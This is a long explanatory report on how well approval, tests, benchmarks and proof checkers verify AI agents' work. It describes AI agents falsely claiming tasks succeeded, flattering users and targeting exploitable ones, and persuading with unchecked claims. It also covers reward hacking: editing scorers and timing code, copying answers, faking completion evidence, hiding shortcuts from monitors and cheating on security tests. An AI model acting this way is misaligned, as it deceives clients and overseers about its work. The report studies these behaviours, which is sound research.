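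The experiment needs repeating with current models. *The Policy Cliff* reinterprets the same figures rather than repeating the experiment. It argues that a flawed reward can make a model switch abruptly to a different style of behaviour, in this case persuasive sophistry, instead of getting gradually worse. This is plausible, and the more rewarding strategy also switches at a threshold in the approval model. But the argument doesn't show whether newer models mislead people as often. Newer models write better arguments than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and they get far more answers right, so they have less to gain from persuasion on questions as easy as these.

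### When the user's reaction is the reward

The evaluators in that experiment were strangers to the model, but a client's own agent may know a good deal about him from the brief and earlier jobs, and his reactions may later be used as training data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Over several rounds, they retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from other language models playing the users.

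Their booking task is the closest to a client accepting finished work. A user asks the agent to book a flight, for example, but the booking software returns an error that the user can't see. If the agent admits the error, the user tends to respond badly. After training, the agent often claimed the booking had gone through. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the trip or kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

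In the approval model, *c* is zero for these jobs, because the software fails however capable the agent is. Each extra point of false acceptance then raises approval by a full point, while an honest report of failure gets a thumbs-down. The wholesale business owner could create the same incentive by giving bad ratings to an agent that admitted it couldn't download last year's sales.

Williams and colleagues used an AI judge to try to filter dishonest conversations out of the training data. The agent stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples also did little in the therapy-style conversations where they tested it, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores could have thought the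 problem was solved.

In another experiment, the model talked to simulated users about their personal problems, and only 2 percent of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while it treated almost everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. If agents learned to do this with clients, an expert who gave an agent trial jobs might learn little about how it treats a trusting client.

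Williams and colleagues used simulated users rather than real ones, wrote the instructions that made them easy to exploit, and chose situations in which they expected trouble. The study therefore shows that models can learn to exploit a weakness in feedback, but not how often real clients have that weakness. The same behaviour appeared in a different family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

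A milder version of the problem appeared in a commercial product in 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Users soon complained that it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. Four days after the release, OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals in training and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback for this update. As a result, OpenAI wrote, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

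OpenAI withdrew the update and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarises a later post-mortem, in which the company concluded that it should test for behavioural problems as it does for safety risks. This is a company's account of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, and it concerns conversation more than finished work, but it shows that the incentive can affect a widely used product without anyone intending it. The flattery was crude enough for users to notice within days. They would have had more trouble noticing that a model had become better at defending wrong answers.

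### Winning against rivals

Agents also compete with one another for approval, which adds pressure because a deliverable only has to look better than its rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played 20 audience members with different personalities, each of whom compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each message.

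A separate AI judge compared the messages with the source material and looked for false or harmful content. Although the instructions told the models to stay truthful, misconduct became more common in 18 of the 20 before-and-after comparisons. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent rise in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs, as do the ones it pairs for elections. The table below groups the results for training with text feedback by run and gives the share of messages with each kind of misconduct.

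| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, comes from the third row. Even after that rise, the judge found no disinformation in more than 95 percent of the posts. In the last row, the model became both more popular and more accurate. Dishonesty doesn't always win customers, either. With the simpler training method, Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost no sales. Competition for approval made these models less truthful in most cases, but usually not by much.

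The falsehoods were often small, and a customer would have no reason to question them. One pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, a material that the product description never mentioned. For the Llama sales model, El and Zou also asked real people which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy the product. The participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly its win rate with the simulated audience. So skills learned from simulated customers can work on real ones, at least in advertising copy. The test didn't measure whether people were more likely to fall for the false claims.

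Selection can have a similar effect without any training. A developer can make several versions of a model and release only the one people like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which scores models using users' votes, allowed this. The site let some companies test versions privately without publishing all the results. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models.

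To find out how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference means nothing, because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. But a company that could choose would publish the higher score. If those are 95 percent margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average through luck alone. Two versions that did differ scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from choosing among many versions, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

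They also showed how much a developer can gain by training on the site's data. As they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned what voters like or got better at the kinds of things they ask. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, though the test with identical copies doesn't require trusting anyone.

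Style probably wins votes too. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to formats popular on Chatbot Arena, but it doesn't measure how much this affects the scores. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes wrote longer answers of lower quality. A business that tries five agents and keeps the one whose reports it likes best runs the same risks, and it has far fewer judgements to rely on than a leaderboard does.

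### How persuasive current systems are

The training experiments used small models, and today's leading systems are much better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares these systems with skilled people. The preprint, which first appeared in June 2026, is by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

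The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to 1,000 pounds. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. After coaching, which included practice against the AI system that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a one-pound bonus to a charity. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for that charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

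Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12 and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). A client reading an agent's account of its own work may be in a similar position. If the report on the sales forecast lists 30 reasons why the method is sound, the number of reasons may reassure the owner even though he hasn't checked any of them.

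But the study measured opinions and small donations, not whether people accepted work. The participants had no workbook to check and didn't have to buy stock based on the answer. The owner can compare the forecast's totals with his ledger, and an agent can't argue away a mismatch. Persuasion has more influence on questions he can't settle this way, such as whether a one-off order counts as regular demand.

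Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the AI systems to persuade, so the results show what the systems can do when someone asks them to and not what an agent does when it hands in a spreadsheet. Nor does skill at persuasion mean that an agent's work is bad. The systems in the study were among the most capable available, and a persuasive agent with a sound forecast may simply save the client from refusing it by mistake. To learn whether persuasion harms clients, researchers would have to give them both sound and defective work, with and without the agent's defence of it, and see which acceptance rate rises more. (The same question arises when the evaluator is an AI system that another model can persuade, and in debate, where two persuasive systems argue against each other and may help the evaluator find the truth.)

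Until someone runs that experiment, a cautious client can look at the deliverable before reading the agent's explanation, and can insist that the explanation be short. Limiting length and speed was the only measure in the study that removed the AI systems' advantage, though even then they were as persuasive as a coached debater.

Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading helps a client less than a voter, because a client usually pays on acceptance and may already have ordered the stock by the time his confidence in the forecast fades.

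## What do objective checks establish, and what do they miss?

An agent's explanation has no effect on a script that only compares the workbook's totals with the ledger. But the script shows only that the totals match, and the owner wants much more. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes the same gap in programming. The evaluator wants the agent to fix a bug, but the grading program can only check whether the code passes a set of tests.

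### What a pass establishes

A *unit test* runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the forecast workbook has a formula for monthly growth, a unit test might give it sales of 100 and then 110 and check that it returns 10 percent. An *end-to-end test* runs the whole program as a user would. It might add an invoice to last year's data, recalculate the workbook and check that next year's total changes. Of these two tests, only the end-to-end test would reveal that the agent had typed numbers into cells that should contain formulas.

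Passing a set of tests proves that the program gave the expected results on the tested inputs. Whether it is also evidence about other inputs depends on how the tester chose them. If the tests are a random sample of the cases the client will meet, a program that fails on a share *p* of cases passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 34 tests, the average in the programming collection that Wen and colleagues used, a program that fails 8.4 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 tests, all passed. But programmers seldom pick tests at random. They test the cases they can think of, which may find more faults per test but gives no estimate of how often the program will fail in use.

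The owner's accuracy test has another weakness, because the agent can keep trying methods until one passes. Suppose a useless forecasting method has a 10 percent chance of coming within 5 percent of sales on past months by luck. If the agent tries 20 unrelated useless methods, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will pass. The agent may submit that one in good faith, and the owner will see the pass but not the failed attempts.

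Some jobs change a system instead of producing a file. If the owner also wants the forecast quantities entered in his stock-ordering system, a script can read the records afterwards and compare them with the workbook. This *final-state inspection* does not depend on what the agent says it did. It would have exposed the false reports in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, where some agents claimed to have made bookings when the software had returned an error.

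A pass establishes that the records held the right values when the script read them. It doesn't show how the values got there or whether the agent changed anything else. If the agent deleted a supplier while fixing an import error, the script will detect the deletion only if it also checks the supplier records. In CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, the agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability, and the grader checks for an effect on the target server, such as a crash. CAISI found that some agents caused the right effect without using that vulnerability.

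A third kind of check compares the deliverable with a *reference answer*, such as the ledger total or the secret code that an agent has to find in a security puzzle. A pass establishes that the two agree, so it is only as good as the reference answer and the rule for what counts as agreement. It doesn't show how the agent got the answer. CAISI caught agents copying the secret code from solutions posted online. The check also requires a known answer, and next year's sales aren't known yet, so the owner tests the method on past months and has to assume that next year will resemble them.

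A *machine-checked proof* establishes a statement for every case it covers, including cases that nobody has tried. In Lean, a widely used programming language for mathematics, someone writes the statement and its proof in a formal notation, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. For example, an agent could prove that its code always gives an annual total equal to the sum of the twelve months, whatever the monthly figures are. It couldn't prove that the forecast will come within 5 percent of next year's sales, because that depends on what customers do. Someone also has to check which axioms the proof relies on and whether the formal statement matches what the client meant.

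A *cryptographic proof* establishes that a stated program ran correctly, but not that it was the right program to run. To keep the data confidential, the agent first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the data without revealing them. The proof then shows that the agreed program gave the stated result on the committed data. Faking such a proof is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but the proof does not show that the data are real. An agent could make up the retailers' sales figures, commit to them, and correctly prove that the test on them gave an error of 4 percent. The retailers could prevent this by digitally signing their figures, provided the program checks the signatures.

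### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Programming offers the best evidence on how often a pass means that the work is acceptable, because open-source projects have both test suites and *maintainers*, who decide which changes to merge into the project's code. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared these two standards in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 real tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' own programmers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each task. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and its code passed all of them 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 points.

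METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that the project could not merge any of them without substantial further work. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems such as code that was hard to read or maintain. One of the four hadn't implemented the core function correctly, which the tests were meant to detect. METR estimated that a programmer would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken.

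Other objective checks could catch some of these problems. A program can easily check formatting rules, which METR's test suite didn't cover, and other programs can measure how much of the new code its tests run. But a programmer probably has to judge whether the documentation is clear and whether the next programmer will be able to maintain the code.

Four passing submissions are a very small sample, and METR's own staff judged them by the standards of large, mature projects, which are stricter than most. METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with actual maintainers as judges and with SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI programming. That benchmark has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the original problem report and the code from before the fix, and submits a *patch*, a proposed change to the code. The patch passes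 if it makes previously failing tests succeed without breaking the tests that already worked.

METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches for 95 problems. The patches were written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes. They also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, though they may have recognised some of the human ones.

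The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches. If all of those patches were sound, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32 percent of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test suite's. METR's figures imply that out of every 100 AI patches, about 58 passed the tests and the maintainers would have merged about 23, or 34 after the adjustment. Without the adjustment, they accepted about 40 percent of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68 percent of the human ones.

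The 68 percent figure comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars don't include. The main result would hold even if the true figure were 55 percent, because the gap would still be about 16 points. The gap also appeared in all three projects. METR found that it may be growing, because the tests' pass rate rose faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but that difference in growth mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the best model of each period.

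Maintainers who rejected a patch could give one of three main reasons: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

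A refusal over quality doesn't always mean that the tests passed bad work. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care how readable it is, whereas a maintainer may have to work with the code for ten years. The clearest false acceptances are patches that pass the tests but are refused because they don't solve the problem, since those are no use to either person.

METR's study favoured the agents by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault among the passing submissions in the earlier study. But it allowed the agents only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and newer models may well do better. It is a mistake, though, to read a benchmark score as the share of jobs an agent can finish. METR also estimated the task length,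 in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed half the time. It was about 50 minutes when the work was judged by tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. These estimates are rough because most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified take people a similar length of time.

### Sound work that fails the tests

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have refused. It had maintainers review failing patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where a patch worth merging had failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests that the tests are much less reliable than that. It audited 138 of the 500 problems and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of those audited. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July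 2026), estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, were broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro in February but withdrew the recommendation in July.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 (public set) |
| Tasks audited | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts | An automated filter flagged them as probably faulty |
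| Who judged them | At least six software engineers per task; another team rechecked any fault they reported | AI agents with a researcher, and separately five software engineers per task |
| Tasks found faulty | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The Decoder reported it as a share of the entire benchmark, which would mean almost 300 faulty problems. The audit established 82, and it doesn't show how many of the other 362 are faulty. Similarly, OpenAI closely reviewed only the 286 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so some of the remaining 445 may also be broken.

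OpenAI found two main faults in SWE-bench Verified. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that don't matter. One problem is to make a diagram tool take account of the data types that programmers note in their code. The tests check for a function called get_annotation, which was in the original programmer's solution but isn't mentioned in the problem description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered things that the description didn't mention. For example, the original patch for one problem in a mathematics library fixed three bugs, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

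The wholesale business owner could easily make both mistakes. His script might look for the forecast on a sheet called "Projection" when the brief doesn't name the sheet, or check for a breakdown by region that he forgot to request. He would notice the problem if he opened the workbook, but not if he saw only the word "failed".

These faults remained despite careful checking. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three engineers on each, to remove unfair tests and vague descriptions. OpenAI kept 500, and at least 82 of those turned out to be faulty.

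As agents improve, faulty tests can account for a larger share of their failures, so a failure becomes weaker evidence that the agent made a mistake. An agent that solves half of the 500 problems fails 250, and the 82 faulty problems can account for at most a third of those failures. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9 percent, which leaves about 95 failures, and the faulty problems could account for up to 86 percent of them.

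A model can also pass a faulty test because the original solution was in its training data. The problems come from public projects, whose code many models are trained on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required an option that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included information from the project's release notes about when the option had appeared. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions. A pass in such a case partly reflects the training data, so it is weaker evidence of how the model will perform on a client's private code, which won't have been in that data.

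SWE-bench Pro also has errors in both directions. Some of its tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1 percent. The best models score 80.3 percent, which they could not have reached without passing some of the tasks that auditors considered unfair because of other faults, such as an over-strict test or a misleading description. Perhaps they guessed what the tests wanted or remembered the original code.

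OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor. The Decoder points out that leaked solutions can inflate rival models' scores on a benchmark, which gives OpenAI a reason to want this one retired. Its February audit does reproduce the description of the get_annotation problem and the line of test code that requires the function, so anyone can see that the description doesn't mention it. But the audit gives only a few such examples, so readers have to trust OpenAI on most of the 82.

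The audit and METR's spot check are hard to reconcile exactly. The spot check covered only 27 problems, which were not a random sample, and many of the patches written for a problem with an unfair test still deserve to fail. METR's conclusion holds even if its assumption was too optimistic. If maintainers would have merged one in ten of the patches that failed the tests, the average gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18.

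### What a proof checker settles, and what it leaves to readers

Mathematics should be the easiest place to rely on an objective check, since a proof is either valid or not and the proof checker Lean can be used to determine which. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results by an OpenAI model, which OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a formal proof that a computer can recheck. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that they come from an unreleased model and that "many of the proofs" have Lean versions. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

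By late November, about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's release of AI mathematical work had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The repository carries a warning that some of the others "could have issues", quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release. The index marks whole groups of manuscripts as having Lean code, so a reader still has to check which claims in a group the code covers.

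Errors appeared within a day, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Lean catches this kind of error because the step that contains the wrong sign no longer follows from the one before.

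Mathematicians haven't had time to check all 722 manuscripts, so three withdrawals don't establish a low error rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, so the success rate is lower than the size of the release might suggest. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

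A Lean proof of a statement is better evidence that the statement is true than a referee's report. That is enough for a mathematician who only needs to use the statement in a proof of her own, but to learn why it is true or use the method on another problem, she needs a paper she can follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

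Lean can't establish whether a result is worth having, either. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Specialists in other fields have to make the same kind of judgement about the rest of the batch, and the summaries alone run to about 40 pages.

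The paper and the Lean code can also differ, in which case Lean has not checked the paper's argument. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its model spent about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 translating it into Lean and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two versions and finds places where the Lean code makes stronger assumptions than the paper and so proves less than the paper claims. The mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led a study of it, believes that the Lean code contains a solution, though not quite the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its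 models may have found two different proofs.

Someone therefore has to compare the Lean statement with the paper, but this is far less work than checking the proof. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean and shows each assumption in the code beside the matching phrase in the paper. The paper's author can confirm the assumptions one by one without reading the proofs, which matters when the code for a single paper runs to about 26,000 lines. For one paper on causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two, neither of them a main result.

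## How do AI agents cheat objective checks, and how often?

A test suite can pass bad work because nobody wrote a test that would have caught the fault. An agent can also make a check pass without doing the work the check is supposed to measure, which is called *reward hacking*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) prefers the word "cheating", which its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. The word doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

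### Four ways to beat a check

An agent can *find the answer* instead of working it out. It may look up a published solution or come across the answer key on the machine where it is working. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents searching a software project's version history for later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. It also reports that agents' performance fell by about 15 percent when Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

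An agent can *fit the visible tests*. Section 4 described a unit test that gives a growth formula sales of 100 and then 110 and expects 10 percent. A formula that always returns 10 percent would pass. So would a program that recognises each test input and returns a stored answer, which is harder to spot in a long piece of code.

An agent can *alter the scorer*, for instance by editing the test file or the expected results. METR saw a version of this when it tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. In a task that rewarded fast code, o3 replaced the timing functions with its own, which reported very short running times, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. METR found reward hacking in about 1 to 2 percent of o3's test cases.

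Finally, an agent can *fake evidence of completion*. It may report that all the tests passed when it never ran them. Mazeika told IT Brew that his team first noticed reward hacking in the Remote Labor Index, where agents used image generators to fake 3D renderings. Final-state inspection avoids relying on faked evidence, but only if the agent can't edit the inspection script.

Agents sometimes cheat even when they understand the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models exploited bugs in its scoring code, yet disavowed such strategies when asked and showed that they knew users didn't want them.

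### Why automatic rewards can teach cheating

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to repeat whatever passed the automatic check, including shortcuts. A simple calculation shows why hard tasks are the most dangerous. Suppose that a share *x* of the model's attempts at a task use a shortcut that passes with probability *s*. The rest are honest and pass with probability *h*. If each round of training makes the model reproduce the mix of attempts that passed, the share of shortcuts in the next round is:

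new *x* = *xs* / (*xs* + (1 − *x*)*h*)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a shortcut by *s*/*h*. The table shows the case where shortcuts start at 2 percent of attempts and always pass.

| Honest attempts that pass | Shortcuts after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 9.3% | 33.8% | 98.5% |
| 2% | 50.5% | 98.1% | Almost 100% |

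Real training changes an agent in much smaller steps, but in the same direction. If the agent rarely succeeds honestly, training has little to reinforce except cheating.

The developer can look for shortcuts and withhold the reward from those it finds. In the last row, shortcuts stop spreading only if the developer catches more than 98 percent of them, because otherwise they still pass more often than honest attempts. If the developer also deducts a point for each shortcut caught, catching slightly more than 49 percent is enough for honest attempts to earn more reward on average. Either way, the shortcuts that still earn a reward are the ones the detector misses. Mazeika worries that training environments may in this way inadvertently teach models to hide their shortcuts from monitors.

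*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that Anthropic rolled back. The company had added a reward for honesty, and its agents learned to game it by filling their work with disclaimers. They also learned to address reviewers not mentioned in their instructions.

But an agent may not learn to exploit a reward even when it could. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to train models to hack them through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* suggests that the Qwen 3 models it used may not carry the habit over from one problem to another. Models in the GPT-OSS family carried it over much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples. In terms of the formula, a shortcut that a model learns on one task may still have an *x* of zero on the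 next, which leaves nothing to multiply.

### How often agents cheat

AISI's figures come from cybersecurity tests in which an agent must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Each test has a defined scope and rules. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each and that an AI monitor read what each agent did.

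All five models cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. The margin of error is about 3 points, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

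When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they admitted the action but said it was permitted, perhaps out of genuine misunderstanding. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

The security company Dreadnode ran a larger study on similar tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty problems from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles. When given no instructions about cheating, the models tried to cheat on 33.0 percent of tasks. Of their 210 passes, 78 (37.1 percent) involved cheating. The only model that never cheated, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved no problems under those conditions.

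CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, covers more kinds of work, with ten categories that include mathematical research, creative writing, protein design and client deliverables. Most tasks contain a planted clue that leads to an answer the agent shouldn't use. For example, a manager asks for a protein design to assess the agent's ability, and an old log file mentions where a colleague's accepted designs are stored. Opening those designs counts as cheating, but finding the log doesn't.

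At launch, cheating rates ran from 48.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5 percent for Grok 4.6, according to Infobae. Phan and colleagues' paper has a wider range, from 11.2 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. These are averages over ten categories, and rates vary widely between them. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2 percent of board games but on every knowledge-work task. More than half of Opus 5.5's overall rate comes from mathematical research, where it opened planted material in 62 percent of cases. It never cheated in five of the other categories.

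One category, sycophancy, measures how far a model's forecasts shift toward the user's opinion, so even the overall score isn't strictly a share of tasks.

BaitBench, a 2026 benchmark by Prasad and colleagues, gives agents machine-learning assignments with a flaw planted in the data. Exploiting the flaw raises a model's score on the public test but doesn't work on a hidden one. Seven leading agents exploited it in 57.1 percent of runs, and five of them did so more than half the time.

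The lowest cheating rate comes from a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

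Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample. A model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen situations could, at 95 percent confidence, still cheat in up to 11 percent of situations of that kind. A model that rarely cheats on a test may also cheat more often at work. OpenAI's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

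### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What counts as cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules | 7.8–14.1% of runs |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instruction | Looking for published solutions or probing the test system | 33.0% of tasks |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, sternest instruction | The same | 8.5% of tasks |
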